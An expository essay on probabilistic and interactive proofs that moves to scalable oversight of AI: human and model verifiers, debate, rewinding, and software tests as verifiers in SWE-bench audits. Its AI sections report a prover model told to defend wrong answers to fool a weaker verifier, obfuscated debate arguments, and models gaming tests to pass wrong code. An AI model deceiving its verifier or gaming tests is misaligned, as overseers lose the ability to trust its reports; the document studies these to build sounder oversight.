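Mathematicians do not count passing a probabilistic primality test as proof that a number is prime, even though they can make the test's error as small as they like. Michael Rabin's 1980 test, which builds on work by Gary Miller, checks whether a number n is prime by picking random numbers below n and looking for a "witness", a number with an easily checked property that proves n composite. A prime has no witnesses. If n is composite, at least three quarters of the numbers below it are witnesses, so the probability that k random picks all miss them is at most 1/4ᵏ.

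For n = 91, b is a witness unless b⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 1 or 90 when divided by 91. With b = 2 the remainder is 57, so 91 is composite (it is 7 × 13). Only 18 of the 90 possible choices of b are not witnesses.

In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) looks for an epistemic reason, one to do with truth and knowledge, for rejecting probabilistic proofs. The risk of error can't be the reason, because mathematicians accept trial division, which checks every possible divisor up to √n and takes about 10¹⁵⁰ divisions for a 300-digit number. Rabin's test needs so few calculations that its total chance of error, including both slips and unlucky random choices, can be lower.

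Fallis also points out that errors in ordinary proofs are not always easier to correct later. Mathematicians took eleven years to find the mistake in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, whereas anyone who doubts a result from Rabin's test can draw more numbers. The wish to understand why a theorem holds doesn't explain the refusal to count Rabin's test as proof either, since trial division counts as proof and provides little understanding. Mathematicians may object more to being wrong through bad luck than through a mistake, but Fallis sees no reason why the difference should matter so much to them.

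Easwaran offers a reason that concerns the community more than the individual. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Proofs that leave routine steps to the reader can meet this standard. Probabilistic proofs aren't transferable because the reader must also believe that the author chose the numbers at random. An author could report that 91 passed with 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. All five calculations are correct, and the probability that five random choices would all pass is only 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. But the author may have picked them from the 18 numbers that don't expose 91 as composite.

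Mathematicians could agree on a fixed list of test numbers, such as successive digits of π, so that authors couldn't choose the numbers to suit n. But authors could still choose n to suit the list, especially if they needed only one prime from some large set. Easwaran doesn't conclude that mathematics must insist on transferability. Readers of experimental science have to trust that the experiment took place as described, and settle for being able to reproduce it. Mathematicians could do the same and would gain many more results.

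Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, denies that there is a difference. When an author writes that 2^6,972,593 − 1 is prime, as readers can verify with Rabin's test, the mathematical content is the claim and the method. The numbers the author drew are history, like a remark that the author first proved a lemma another way. Readers can draw their own numbers, and though they won't repeat the author's exact steps, neither do readers who fill the gaps in a proof sketch. Readers can check even a statement as simple as 3/10 < 4/13 in several ways.

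Jackson's answer works for prime numbers because the test needs no prover, so any reader with a computer can be the verifier. In an interactive proof, a reader can repeat the test with fresh coins only if the prover will answer again. Without the prover, readers have only the record, and Easwaran's worry applies again.

Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, grants that probabilistic proofs may justify belief but argues that they can't give knowledge. If someone could know from Rabin's test that n is prime, they could deduce, and so know, that any particular untested number b isn't a witness, since primes have no witnesses. Hamami compares this with an urn whose balls are either all white or more than three quarters black. After many white draws, the next ball is very unlikely to be black, but few people would say they know it won't be. Most philosophers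 likewise deny that anyone can know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost. Hamami accepts that Rabin's test responds to whether n is prime, but the belief about b is insensitive, because the person would still hold it if b were a witness that the random draws had missed.

Hamami also claims that when the test declares a number prime, the probability that it is right is above 1 − 1/4ᵏ. This confuses the probability that a composite number passes with the probability that a number that passes is composite. About one in 690 random 300-digit numbers is prime, so after five rounds the bound guarantees posterior odds of only about 1,024 to 690 that the number is prime, a probability of about 60%. The true probability is much higher, because most composite numbers of that size have far more witnesses than the minimum. Hamami's argument still holds, since more rounds bring the probability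 as close to 1 as anyone likes.

A more serious problem is that the argument may rule out too much. Hamami says users of Rabin's test have evidence against each result because they know the test sometimes errs. Mathematicians also know that journals sometimes publish false proofs. If knowing a theorem from a long published proof lets them deduce that its conclusion isn't one of the false ones, they seem to be in the same position as someone with a lottery ticket.

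### Records that anyone could have written

Zero-knowledge protocols show how little a record may prove by itself. In the following example, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Peggy claims to know a number x such that 5ˣ = 8. (Real protocols use primes hundreds of digits long, for which nobody knows a practical way to find x.)

1. Peggy picks a random number r and sends Victor C = 5ʳ.
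2. Victor tosses a coin and asks for either r or x + r.
3. Peggy sends the answer. Victor checks that 5 raised to that power equals C in the first case, or 8C in the second.

Peggy's secret is x = 6. If she picks r = 4, then C = 4. If Victor asks for x + r, she sends 10, and he confirms that 5¹⁰ and 8 × 4 both leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. Someone who doesn't know x can prepare a correct answer for either r or x + r, but not for both, because subtracting one answer from the other would give x. The soundness error of one round is therefore 1/2.

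Victor could have written the same record without Peggy. He decides that the question will be x + r, makes up the answer 10, and works backwards to the C that passes the check, which is 4. His forged record is then identical to the real one. Since r is random in a genuine round and the made-up answer is random in a forged one, every possible record is equally common in both. This is also why the protocol reveals nothing about x, because Victor can't have learned anything from a conversation he could have written himself.

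After 20 live rounds, Victor's belief that Peggy knows x has passed a test with a severity of at least 0.999999. If he shows the record to Carol, who can't tell whether he forged it, the severity for her is zero. Filming the conversation doesn't help if Peggy and Victor could have agreed on the questions beforehand. Carol can question Peggy herself, using her own coins, or Peggy can use the Fiat–Shamir method, which prevents anyone from starting with the question and working backwards. If retrying until a forgery succeeds is also infeasible, the Fiat–Shamir record is transferable in Easwaran's sense.

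Mayo holds that evidence depends on the procedure as well as the data, and here the same written record is excellent evidence for one person and worthless for another. Her opponents accept the likelihood principle, which says that the evidence in the data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes them. Their best answer is that Victor and Carol have different data, because Victor also observed that he tossed each coin after C arrived, while Carol observed only that Victor gave her a record.

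Likelihoods also give a sensible result for Carol. Suppose she thinks Victor would forge a record with probability q if Peggy didn't know x, and would certainly have a good one if Peggy did. The record then favours Peggy's claim by a factor of at most 1/q. If q is 0.1, the factor can't exceed 10, whether the record covers 20 rounds or 2,000.

Both sides can therefore explain why a forged record is worthless. They disagree only where the procedure changes the error probabilities but not the likelihoods. Suppose Victor's notes on the burger test show 20 rounds, with failures in rounds 7 and 20. If he had planned 20 rounds, the severity is at least 0.9998. If he had planned to stop at the second failure, an earlier stop would have been a less favourable result. A bluffer gets through 19 rounds with at most one failure with probability 20/2¹⁹, so the severity is at least 0.99996. The likelihoods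 are the same under both plans, and a likelihoodist would add that Victor's plan for stopping has nothing to do with the burgers. Mayo would say that the plan determines what other results the test could have produced. The choice between the two views hardly affects the conclusion here.

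## Soundness guarantees for answers given by AI systems

The verifiers described so far carry out every check correctly. But a person reviewing an AI system's answer will sometimes misread a number or compare the wrong entries, and an honest system will sometimes give a reply too vague to check. Zhang and colleagues extend the soundness bound to allow for both.

### A person as the verifier

In their protocol, a language model makes a claim, and a person asks it for details and checks them. If the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts, the organiser might ask whether Lee can attend both of Lee's sessions. The model has to cite the two entries, and the organiser compares them with the records. If the records show a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the sessions overlap, so the check fails and the organiser rejects the claim. Under the stopping rule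 described earlier, each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated error. If time runs out first, the organiser rejects the claim by default. Questions that only ask for an explanation take up time but add no evidence.

The person must know two figures for each check in advance:

- q is the greatest probability that a false claim passes if the person carries out the check correctly.
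- c is the least probability that the person does carry it out correctly, whatever the model has just replied.

If a check has soundness error q and is carried out correctly with probability c, a false claim fails it with probability at least c(1 − q) and so passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). This bound assumes the worst case, in which a botched check always passes. If q is 1/2 and c is 0.9, the bound is 0.55 instead of 0.5, and each pass multiplies the evidence by 1.82 instead of 2.

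By Theorem 1 in the paper, the person then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its replies. The proof uses Ville's inequality. Theorem 2 covers true claims and uses a third quantity, a, the minimum probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply. If K passes are enough to reach the threshold in the time available, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (ac)ᴷ. If a and c vary between rounds, the bound is the product of the values of ac for each round.

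The next table applies both theorems to a check with q = 1/2, an honest model with a = 0.99, and a limit of 5% on false acceptances.

| Chance that the person does a check correctly (c) | Passes needed | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.25 |

The person's mistakes hardly change the number of passes needed, but they can cause many true claims to fail, because a single failed check ends the review.

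The theorems don't give values for q, c or a. In the best cases, q follows from the structure of the task. A value for c is harder to justify, because it has to hold after every possible reply, including an accurate one that the model has laid out confusingly. A success rate averaged over many reviewers doesn't establish that c holds for every reply. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the protocol on people.

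Even with all three figures, the review may be too long to be practical. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, with one on availability for each session and two for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If the organiser checks requirements at random and makes no more than one mistake in ten, reaching the 5% limit takes 332 passes in a row. If only one check in five is random and the others follow the organiser's suspicions, it takes 1,663. Checks based on suspicion may well find conflicts sooner, but they don't count towards the limit because nobody knows how likely they are to do so.

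Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks. A conflict would then escape only if the organiser made a mistake on it both times, which has a probability of at most 1%. (An organiser who makes this many mistakes would also have to look again at each apparent conflict, or few good schedules would survive.)

### Many small checks or one large one

Zhang and colleagues also compare a series of small checks with one check of the whole claim. In their example, a person reviews a claimed product of two 20 × 20 matrices, with arithmetic modulo 101. The person should accept a false product at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. They can either multiply the matrices directly, which exposes any error if done correctly, or run Freivalds' test five times, each time with a new random column of zeros and ones.

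| Review | Assumed chance of doing each check correctly | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct multiplication | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.938 |
| Five runs of Freivalds' test | about 0.99 | 0.033 | 0.911 |

Only the five small checks meet both targets. Four would let a false product through up to 6.5% of the time, and six would lower the guarantee for true products to about 89%.

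The result depends heavily on the assumed figures, which come from a formula where reliability falls as the person has more to read and keep in mind. If the direct multiplication were assumed to be half as burdensome, it would also meet both targets, with errors of about 3.4% each way.

The 6.2% bound for direct multiplication is also very cautious, because someone who makes a slip in multiplying will usually get a matrix that doesn't match the claimed one and reject it. The bound would be realistic only if mistakes tended to end in acceptance, as they might if a tired reviewer stopped halfway and approved the product.

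### A language model as the verifier

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) used a second language model as the verifier. They do not claim formal soundness, because such a verifier can miss errors, with no bound on how often.

The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts, rejects, or challenges the weakest of these claims, for up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The system reported answers to 77% of them, with an accuracy of 84.2%, about 30 percentage points higher than on the rest.

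Zhang and colleagues give different figures for the same two models. Of 108 answers accepted unchanged, 93.5% were right. They also separate the runs by whether the prover's first answer was right, which is closer to how soundness and completeness work. Their second test uses 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set that covers many subjects. All the models have since been superseded.

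| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged | Ratio of right to wrong rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) | 1.5 |
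| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 2.0 |

The last column gives the estimated Bayes factor of an acceptance. For GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, an acceptance multiplied the odds that the answer was right by about 12, although with only 45 wrong answers, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 15%. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The difference may be chance, but either way its acceptance was little evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check the hard claims and challenged only what it partly understood.

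In another test, the prover, Sonnet, received the correct answer to each GPQA question and an instruction to defend a wrong one. The verifier, Haiku, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 6%. When the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 18, or 9%, though this difference could also be due to chance.

The verifier accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, a higher rate than for its lies. The numbers are small, but a likely reason is that the lies covered all the questions, while the honest mistakes were concentrated on questions that Sonnet found hard. A weaker model from the same family probably found them hard too. Testing a verifier only against deliberate deception could therefore make it look better than it is.

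Trials like these can't show that the soundness error is small, because they only put a lower bound on it. If one way of lying succeeds 9% of the time on average, the soundness error is at least 9%, but an untried strategy might succeed much more often.

One version of the system in *Trust but Verify* allows up to six attempts and reports an answer as soon as one attempt ends in an unchanged acceptance. If a verifier had a 15% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer in each attempt, and the prover gave a new defense of it each time, the verifier would have a 62% chance of accepting it at least once in six independent attempts.

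### Models trained to prove their answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum take another approach with what they call self-proving models, which they train to give an answer and then prove to a verifier, through an interactive proof, that it is correct. The verifier is a fixed program specified by hand, and its soundness bound holds against every prover, so flaws in training can't weaken the bound.

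Completeness holds only on average over some distribution of inputs. A model might convince the verifier on 95% of typical inputs but much less often on unusual ones. Someone with an unusual input would often get a rejection, but would still be very unlikely to accept a wrong answer. The main restriction is that the problem must already have an interactive proof, so the method can't handle a question such as whether a contract is well drafted.

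Prover–verifier games also train models to give answers that a weaker verifier can check, but usually to improve the models rather than to certify a particular answer. In some versions, the verifier learns as well. Theorists have studied when the equilibria of these games, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, correspond to valid proof systems. Training may stop short of such an equilibrium, and a verifier that has learned to resist one prover may still accept wrong answers from another. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others in which the training still made solutions easier for people to check in a limited time.

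### When correctness depends on human judgement

For tasks like the contract, theorists treat human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can consult but whose inner workings the verifier can't see. An oracle can also stand for a database or a laboratory test. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi look for single-prover protocols in which the verifier consults the oracle far less often than the computation does.

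*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no protocol can succinctly verify every computation that queries an oracle whose answers are random. This holds even if the verifier can ask the prover follow-up questions and only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

Suppose an expert has made 1,000 yes-or-no judgements with no pattern to them, and the prover falsely claims that the number of yeses is odd. The prover picks one judgement at random, pretends it went the other way, which would make the number odd, and otherwise does what an honest prover would do. If the verifier looks up ten of the expert's judgements, it finds the altered one with probability 1%, because nothing in the prover's behaviour points to it. Otherwise the verifier sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true. A verifier that always accepts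 true claims from honest provers will therefore accept this false one 99% of the time.

Shamir's theorem doesn't help here, because his protocol needs to turn the whole computation into a polynomial, and a list of patternless judgements has no short formula.

#### Spot checks on robust computations

The example is difficult because a single judgement can change the result. Chen, Kalai and Xi call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They write this fraction as ε, but we use ρ here to avoid confusion with soundness error.

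Suppose 620 of the 1,000 judgements are yes, and the prover claims that most are no. Any list of judgements that supports this claim must misreport at least 121 of them. If the prover has to commit to a list before the verifier chooses which entries to look up, each random check has at least a 12.1% chance of finding a false entry. The chance that 36 checks all miss is less than 1%, and about the same number of checks would be enough for a million judgements with the same proportions.

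In longer computations, one question may depend on the answers to others, so a single false answer can lead to different questions later on. The verifier must then check that the prover asked the right questions as well as that it reported the answers correctly. The number of oracle queries the verifier makes depends on the setting:

| Computation | Provers covered | Soundness error | Verifier's queries, roughly proportional to |
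|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with questions that don't depend on earlier answers | all | 2^(−σ) | σ/ρ |
| Robust, with d levels of questions that can depend on earlier levels | all | 2^(−σ) | σd/ρ |
| Robust, with any dependence between questions | limited computing power | 1/2 | 1/ρ |
| Any, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial | limited computing power | negligible | one query in total |

In the third protocol, the prover uses a hash to commit to its list of questions and answers, and the verifier checks 2/ρ random entries. If ρ is 1%, the verifier checks 200 entries, and a list with more than 1% false answers passes every check with probability at most 0.134. The bound of 1/2 also allows for other ways the prover might cheat.

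The last protocol needs only one query because it treats the questions and the answers as two polynomials and compares them at a random point, as in the sum-check protocol. This point usually doesn't correspond to any real question, so a human expert couldn't give the value there. A database can be extended to such points, but the value there generally depends on every entry, so someone trustworthy has to compute it.

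It is less clear how many real tasks are robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi introduce the problem using the example of a long legal contract in which a person would have to judge every passage. If the contract has 1,000 passages and all of them must be acceptable, changing one judgement can change the verdict, as in the example with odd and even numbers.

They suggest that asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer might make a task robust. This makes the verdict on each passage more reliable, but it doesn't help the contract example meet their definition of robustness. With five people per passage, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still change the verdict on the whole contract, and 3/5,000 is a smaller fraction than the 1/1,000 needed with one person per passage. The claim "at least 90% of the passages are acceptable" would be robust if the true share were well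 below or well above 90%. As in property testing, spot checks work for claims that are far from the borderline.

The verifier also needs a description of the computation, including its oracle queries. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to break down in this way.

#### Restoring the prover to an earlier state

The person who runs an AI model can usually save its state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid the hash. Once the model has worked out its list of questions and answers, the verifier saves its state, asks for entry 17, restores the saved state, and asks for entry 502. Restoring the state erases the first question from the model's memory, so its second reply can't depend on that question, just as if a prover had written the whole list down beforehand.

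The protocol also works only for robust computations. The verifier makes a number of queries proportional to 1/ρ and accepts a wrong output with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The guarantee fails if the model can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't restore, such as in an external file.

In a small experiment by Guan and colleagues, the oracle was a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The largest computation called it about 67 million times. The verifier typically needed about 76 queries for a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, roughly one in a trillion. Checking the output was faster than repeating the computation once there were more than about seven million oracle calls, and it took an eighth of the time for the largest computation. Spot-checking 76 answers gives an error this small only if roughly 30% of the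 answers must be false for the output to be wrong. This suggests that the test computations were very robust to false answers, and that many practical tasks would need far more queries.

#### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a way to check computations that aren't robust. The oracle attaches a digital signature to each question and answer, so anyone can confirm that the answer is genuine without asking the oracle again. In the example with 1,000 judgements, a prover would have to forge the expert's signature to alter one. This method works for every computation, but only against provers with limited computing power, and it relies on a standard assumption about hash functions. The signer must also keep the signing key secret and sign only genuine answers.

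With signatures, the expert has to make all 1,000 judgements for the prover. In the other protocols, a model that could accurately predict the expert's judgements wouldn't need to ask for them, so the expert would only have to answer the verifier's spot checks.

### Debate between two models

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI models should argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. This gets around the impossibility result in a different way. Suppose Alice lists the 1,000 judgements but alters one, and Bob knows the real ones. Bob points to the altered entry, and the judge checks it with one query. That is enough, and the computation doesn't have to be robust, because Bob has already found the error.

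The judge's protection therefore depends on Bob. If Bob can't find the altered entry, or lets Alice win, the judge can again only look up entries at random. The soundness bound for a debate holds for every strategy Alice might use, but it assumes that Bob is honest. Without that assumption the soundness error would be 1, because both models could support the same false answer.

According to *How to Avoid Debate*, debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives to debate, and one of them must be truthful. Irving, Christiano and Amodei themselves noted that debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie. This may not hold for long arguments, because a dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many steps that the opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

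Recent theory has made the honest debater's job easier. Prover–estimator debate, an earlier method for dealing with obfuscated arguments, guaranteed only that Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, and that reply could depend on Alice's strategy in a complicated way. It also allowed errors on a small share of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol that Bob can follow. If Alice's claim is false, he then wins with overwhelming probability whatever she does, and this holds for every false claim, not just on average. Bob can efficiently find a faulty step for the human judge to examine. The paper also shows that any protocol that treats human judgement as an oracle needs about as many queries as this one to find a faulty step with constant probability. The guarantee still requires Bob to be able and willing to follow the protocol.

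## Software tests as verifiers: how often wrong answers pass

Code from an AI system is usually checked by a suite of software tests, which is a simpler check than a debate. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the test's author expected. In terms of an interactive proof, the model is the prover, the test suite is the verifier, and the claim is that the code does what the user asked.

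A fixed test suite uses no randomness, and its soundness error is 1 because a program that stores the expected output for every tested input and returns nonsense for all others will always pass. Researchers can still collect wrong programs and measure the share that pass. This share is the suite's false acceptance rate, and it is an average over the programs they collected.

### Audits of SWE-bench

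The best data come from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from reported problems (issues) in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue and the code, but not the tests, and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the problem. Each task also has a reference patch, the fix that the project's developers adopted. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

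The developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fixes, so the tests can miss mistakes that the developers didn't make. In one issue, the code sends a database password to another program that accepts only text, but the original test tries only a text password. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 patches that pass this test but fail when the password is a number.

Wrong solutions were already known to pass the tests for short programming exercises. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, caught some of them by adding many more tests. *SWE-Bench+* (2024), an early check of SWE-bench Verified, classed 12.5% of one GPT-4 agent's fixes as incorrect and 9.8% as incomplete. Later audits are larger, and their methods for identifying wrong patches differ.

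In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new tests. Two of the researchers reviewed each case where a patch and the reference patch gave different results. The team found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. They also found 79 wrong patches that had been marked as passing only because the benchmark's software misread the test logs.

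In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 passing patches from three tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches failed. They then had a model write tests to expose differences in behaviour between a patch and the developers' fix, and found differences for 260 patches. A difference isn't always an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not settle the other 51, often because the issue didn't specify the behaviour.

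The estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong counts only the clear cases. Of 77 patches that behaved differently in the generated tests, 22 were clearly wrong. Applying that rate to all 260 such patches gives about 74 wrong ones. Another 23 failed the developers' tests without showing a difference in the generated tests, bringing the total to 97 of 877 passing patches. If all the unsettled cases were also wrong, the share would be about 31%.

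Yu, Cao and colleagues had a model write wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

| Audit | Passing patches examined | Share found wrong | How the researchers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
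| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584, for 26 tasks with weak tests | 16% | new tests, with human review of differences |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three tools | about 11% | developers' full tests, generated tests and a hand-checked sample |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | 19.8% | strengthened tests |

When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the *UTBoost* tests on their own 11,041 patches, the tests rejected only 105, or 1%, whereas the 16% in the table covers only tasks that the researchers already knew had weak tests.

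The 19.8% figure depends on the new tests being fair. In 53 of the 500 tasks, Yu, Cao and colleagues found that their tests required details specific to the reference patch, and they corrected or removed those tests. Excluding these tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections. They also classified 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. But they didn't check every rejected patch against the issue, so some of the 2,184 may be acceptable alternatives.

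METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses a stricter standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects whether they would accept 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches break other code or don't fix the issue, but others work and are just badly written, so this isn't an estimate of how many passing patches are wrong.

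#### Tests that reject correct code

Tests also reject correct answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. Many tests required details that weren't in the issue, such as the name of a new function. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model often failed them, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

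OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that the main flaw in 4.1% of tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes through. A review by five engineers per task put the figure at 9.4%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could have missed such tests in the remaining tasks.

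In another audit of SWE-bench Pro, the company Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each three times. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. A language model decided which patches were correct, so its mistakes affect both figures.

### An average over one collection of answers

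Most of these audits report what share of passing patches are wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong patches that pass, and it can be much higher. In *SWE-ABS*, 30 agents each attempted 500 tasks, and of the 15,000 attempts, 11,041 passed the original tests and 3,959 failed. If the strengthened tests are right, 2,184 of the passing attempts were wrong. Adding the 3,959 failures gives 6,143 wrong attempts, of which the original tests accepted 36%. For the top agent alone, they accepted 83 of 189 wrong patches, or 44%. Some of the 3,959 failures were probably correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected, and excluding them would raise the overall rate further.

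Both figures depend on which wrong patches were tested, as well as on the test suite. A soundness error of 36% would mean that every wrong patch has at most a 36% chance of passing. An average of 36% doesn't give that guarantee, because when the tests are fixed, some wrong patches always pass and others always fail. Another model may produce more wrong patches that pass.

#### Stronger models

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured how often wrong answers from 17 models passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. An answer counted as wrong if it failed the extended tests from EvalPlus. The rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. More accurate models had higher rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97. A second set of exercises gave a similar result for ten models. Wrong answers from strong models probably pass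 more often because they tend to fail only on unusual inputs, which short test suites rarely include, while those from weak models fail on ordinary inputs.

An earlier paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), found that wrong answers make up a larger share of what passes when the model is weaker. This can be true even if tests miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes, because a weak model makes so many more of them. Suppose a weak model gets 10% of exercises right and 1.5% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model gets 85% right and 31% of its wrong answers pass. Then 12% of the weak model's passing answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

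For verifiers that give a score, resetting the pass mark can remove the effect. Iyengar compared two sizes of the Llama 3.1 model on 500 mathematics problems, using 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) as verifiers. At a fixed pass mark, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. After Iyengar reset the mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9. A test suite that reports only pass or fail has no pass mark to adjust.

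#### Models that work towards the tests

Training a model on test results rewards any code that passes, including wrong code. Stroebl and colleagues warn that such a model may learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests. A model that revises its code after seeing test results is under a milder form of the same pressure. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 449 tasks in which two models revised their code using results from tests that another system had written. The experimenters then ran a separate set of hidden tests on the patches that passed.

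| Model | Passing patches before revision | Of these, failed hidden tests | Passing patches after revision | Of these, failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision raised the number of passing patches by 22 for each model, but the number that passed and then failed the hidden tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. The number of good patches therefore rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o, and a pass after revision was weaker evidence of a good patch than a pass on the first attempt.

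A model may also remember the answer from its training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. The patch may be good, but passing the tests this way is weak evidence that the model could solve a new problem of that kind.

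### Sampling until something passes

A common way to improve a model's results is to generate many answers and submit one that passes the tests. Suppose that 5% of a model's samples are correct, that correct ones always pass, and that wrong ones pass 5% of the time. Each sample is then correct and accepted with probability 0.05, and wrong and accepted with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so about 49% of accepted answers are wrong. If the samples are independent, earlier failures don't change these probabilities, so the first answer to pass is just as likely to be wrong if it comes on the second attempt as on the two-hundredth.

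| Samples allowed | Submits a right answer | Submits a wrong answer | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 20 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| 50 | 51% | 48% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 51% | 49% | 0% |

Iyengar's general formula is that N samples produce a correct submission with probability (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a is the probability that a sample is correct and passes, and s is the probability that a sample passes, correct or not. As N grows, this rises towards an upper limit of a/s.

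To bring the share of wrong answers among accepted answers down to 1% in this example, the verifier would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 1,900. Rerunning the same tests doesn't help, because a program that passed once will normally pass again. For matrix products, eleven runs of Freivalds' test would be enough, since each run uses new random numbers.

#### Hard problems make late passes worse

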